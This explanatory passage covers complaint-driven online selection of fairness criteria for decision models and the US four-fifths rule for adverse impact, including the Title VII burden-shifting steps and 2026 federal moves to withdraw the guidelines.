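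Each criterion is either "fixed" (met) or "unfixed". Fixing one has a cost and unfixes every criterion connected to it. At each step the system pays

$$\text{cost of any fix}+\sum_i \text{loss from complaints about criterion } i$$

The aim is to find the set of fixed criteria with the lowest expected loss from complaints and keep using it. Trying every set is impractical, since 20 criteria could allow about a million sets. Awasthi and colleagues therefore assume that complaints about a criterion depend on only a few other criteria. If each dependency involves at most two criteria, testing four sets per dependency is enough to estimate the loss of every other set. They prove that the average extra loss, compared with using the best set from the start, shrinks towards zero over time.

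A simpler method, fixing a criterion once complaints about it have cost as much as the repair, fails when criteria conflict. *Beyond Individual and Group Fairness* (2020), an earlier treatment of the model, gives a counterexample in which many complaints about one criterion are followed by a single complaint about another that conflicts with it. Suppose each complaint costs 1, the first criterion costs 100 to fix and the second costs 1, and 100 complaints about the first alternate with one about the second. Each repair undoes the previous one, so the method's total cost is 202 per cycle. Leaving the first criterion fixed would cost only 1 per cycle after the initial repair.

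Adding up complaints makes this a weighted sum, with weights set by whoever complains. Awasthi and colleagues warn that counting complaints favours the people who complain most, and that a coordinated group could press for a criterion that makes the system worse overall. They suggest having people or a trained classifier decide which complaints to count and which criteria those complaints concern. Complaints also miss people who don't know they were harmed. In the training-course example, the 160 people who drop out under M1 know what happened to them, but the 80 future finishers whom M2 rejects never learn that they would have succeeded.

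The experiment does not test these risks. Awasthi and colleagues used the Adult census data with five criteria: the true positive rate and AUC for black people, the same for white people, and overall accuracy. In the run they describe, four of the 32 possible sets of criteria were achievable. Their algorithm soon settled on the best set, but they had calculated the "complaints" from the model's measured errors and gaps, so nobody could withhold or exaggerate a complaint.

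Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, replace fixed and unfixed with a setting between 0 and 1, such as the permitted gap in true positive rates. The system still adds up the expected complaint losses, and each change of settings costs

$$\lambda\,\lVert s_t-s_{t-1}\rVert_1$$

where s_t lists the settings at step t. This is λ times the total amount by which the settings move, so the system changes its settings only occasionally. In experiments, methods that used the structure of the graph cut movement costs by more than a factor of three in some systems, with similar total losses.

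In the training-course example, the continuous version allows mixtures of M1 and M2. If complaints grow in proportion to each gap, the total is an ordinary weighted sum and the best choice is still M1 or M2. But a mixture can be better if large gaps provoke disproportionately many complaints. Cortes and colleagues describe minimising the total as maximising social welfare, which assumes that complaints measure harm on a common scale.

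### The four-fifths rule as a constraint

A legal test can impose a limit that no gain on another criterion can offset. The best-known example is the American four-fifths rule, or 80% rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the version published by the EEOC (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate for any racial, ethnic or sex group that is below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact".

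In the training-course example, B's selection rate is 0.64 of A's under M1 and 0.30 under M2, so both rules fail the 0.80 threshold. M1's equal error rates do not change that result, although in a weighted sum they would offset part of the shortfall. Raising a ratio from 0.64 to 0.79 is not enough to pass, and raising it from 0.80 to 1 normally brings no further benefit. With a modestly weighted penalty, both changes would improve the objective, and an employer could accept a violation in return for accuracy.

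A difference smaller than the threshold can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. The guidelines do allow one kind of compensation, between stages of hiring. If the whole process shows no adverse impact, the agencies will usually not examine the separate stages.

Failing the test leads to a demand for justification, not automatically to liability. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a claim under Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination:

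1. The complainant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The third step resembles a test for Pareto dominance, because the alternative must be as good for the employer and better on impact. If accuracy measures effectiveness, M1 is not such an alternative to M2, because M1's error is 0.20 and M2's is 0.155.

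### The rule's standing in late 2026

In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and push employers towards race-based decisions. It also acknowledged that the guidelines were still in effect. An employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* explains that the opinion does not change the statute or the regulations, and that private plaintiffs can still sue.

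Federal agencies have since begun to remove the guidelines. The OPM, which manages federal personnel policy, has issued an interim rule deleting references to them from its regulations. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) took effect on 26 October and rescinds the department's copy, which applied to federal contractors. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned final action on its own copy in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but had not yet issued a final rule. In early December the EEOC's four-fifths rule therefore still appears to be formally in place, though with little federal support. Withdrawing it would not repeal the three steps, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991.

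The opinion also matters for fairness penalties themselves, because the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. By that reasoning, an employer could be liable for training a hiring model with a penalty on the selection gap between racial groups. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a fire department that had discarded promotion test results because white candidates did better. The department lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.
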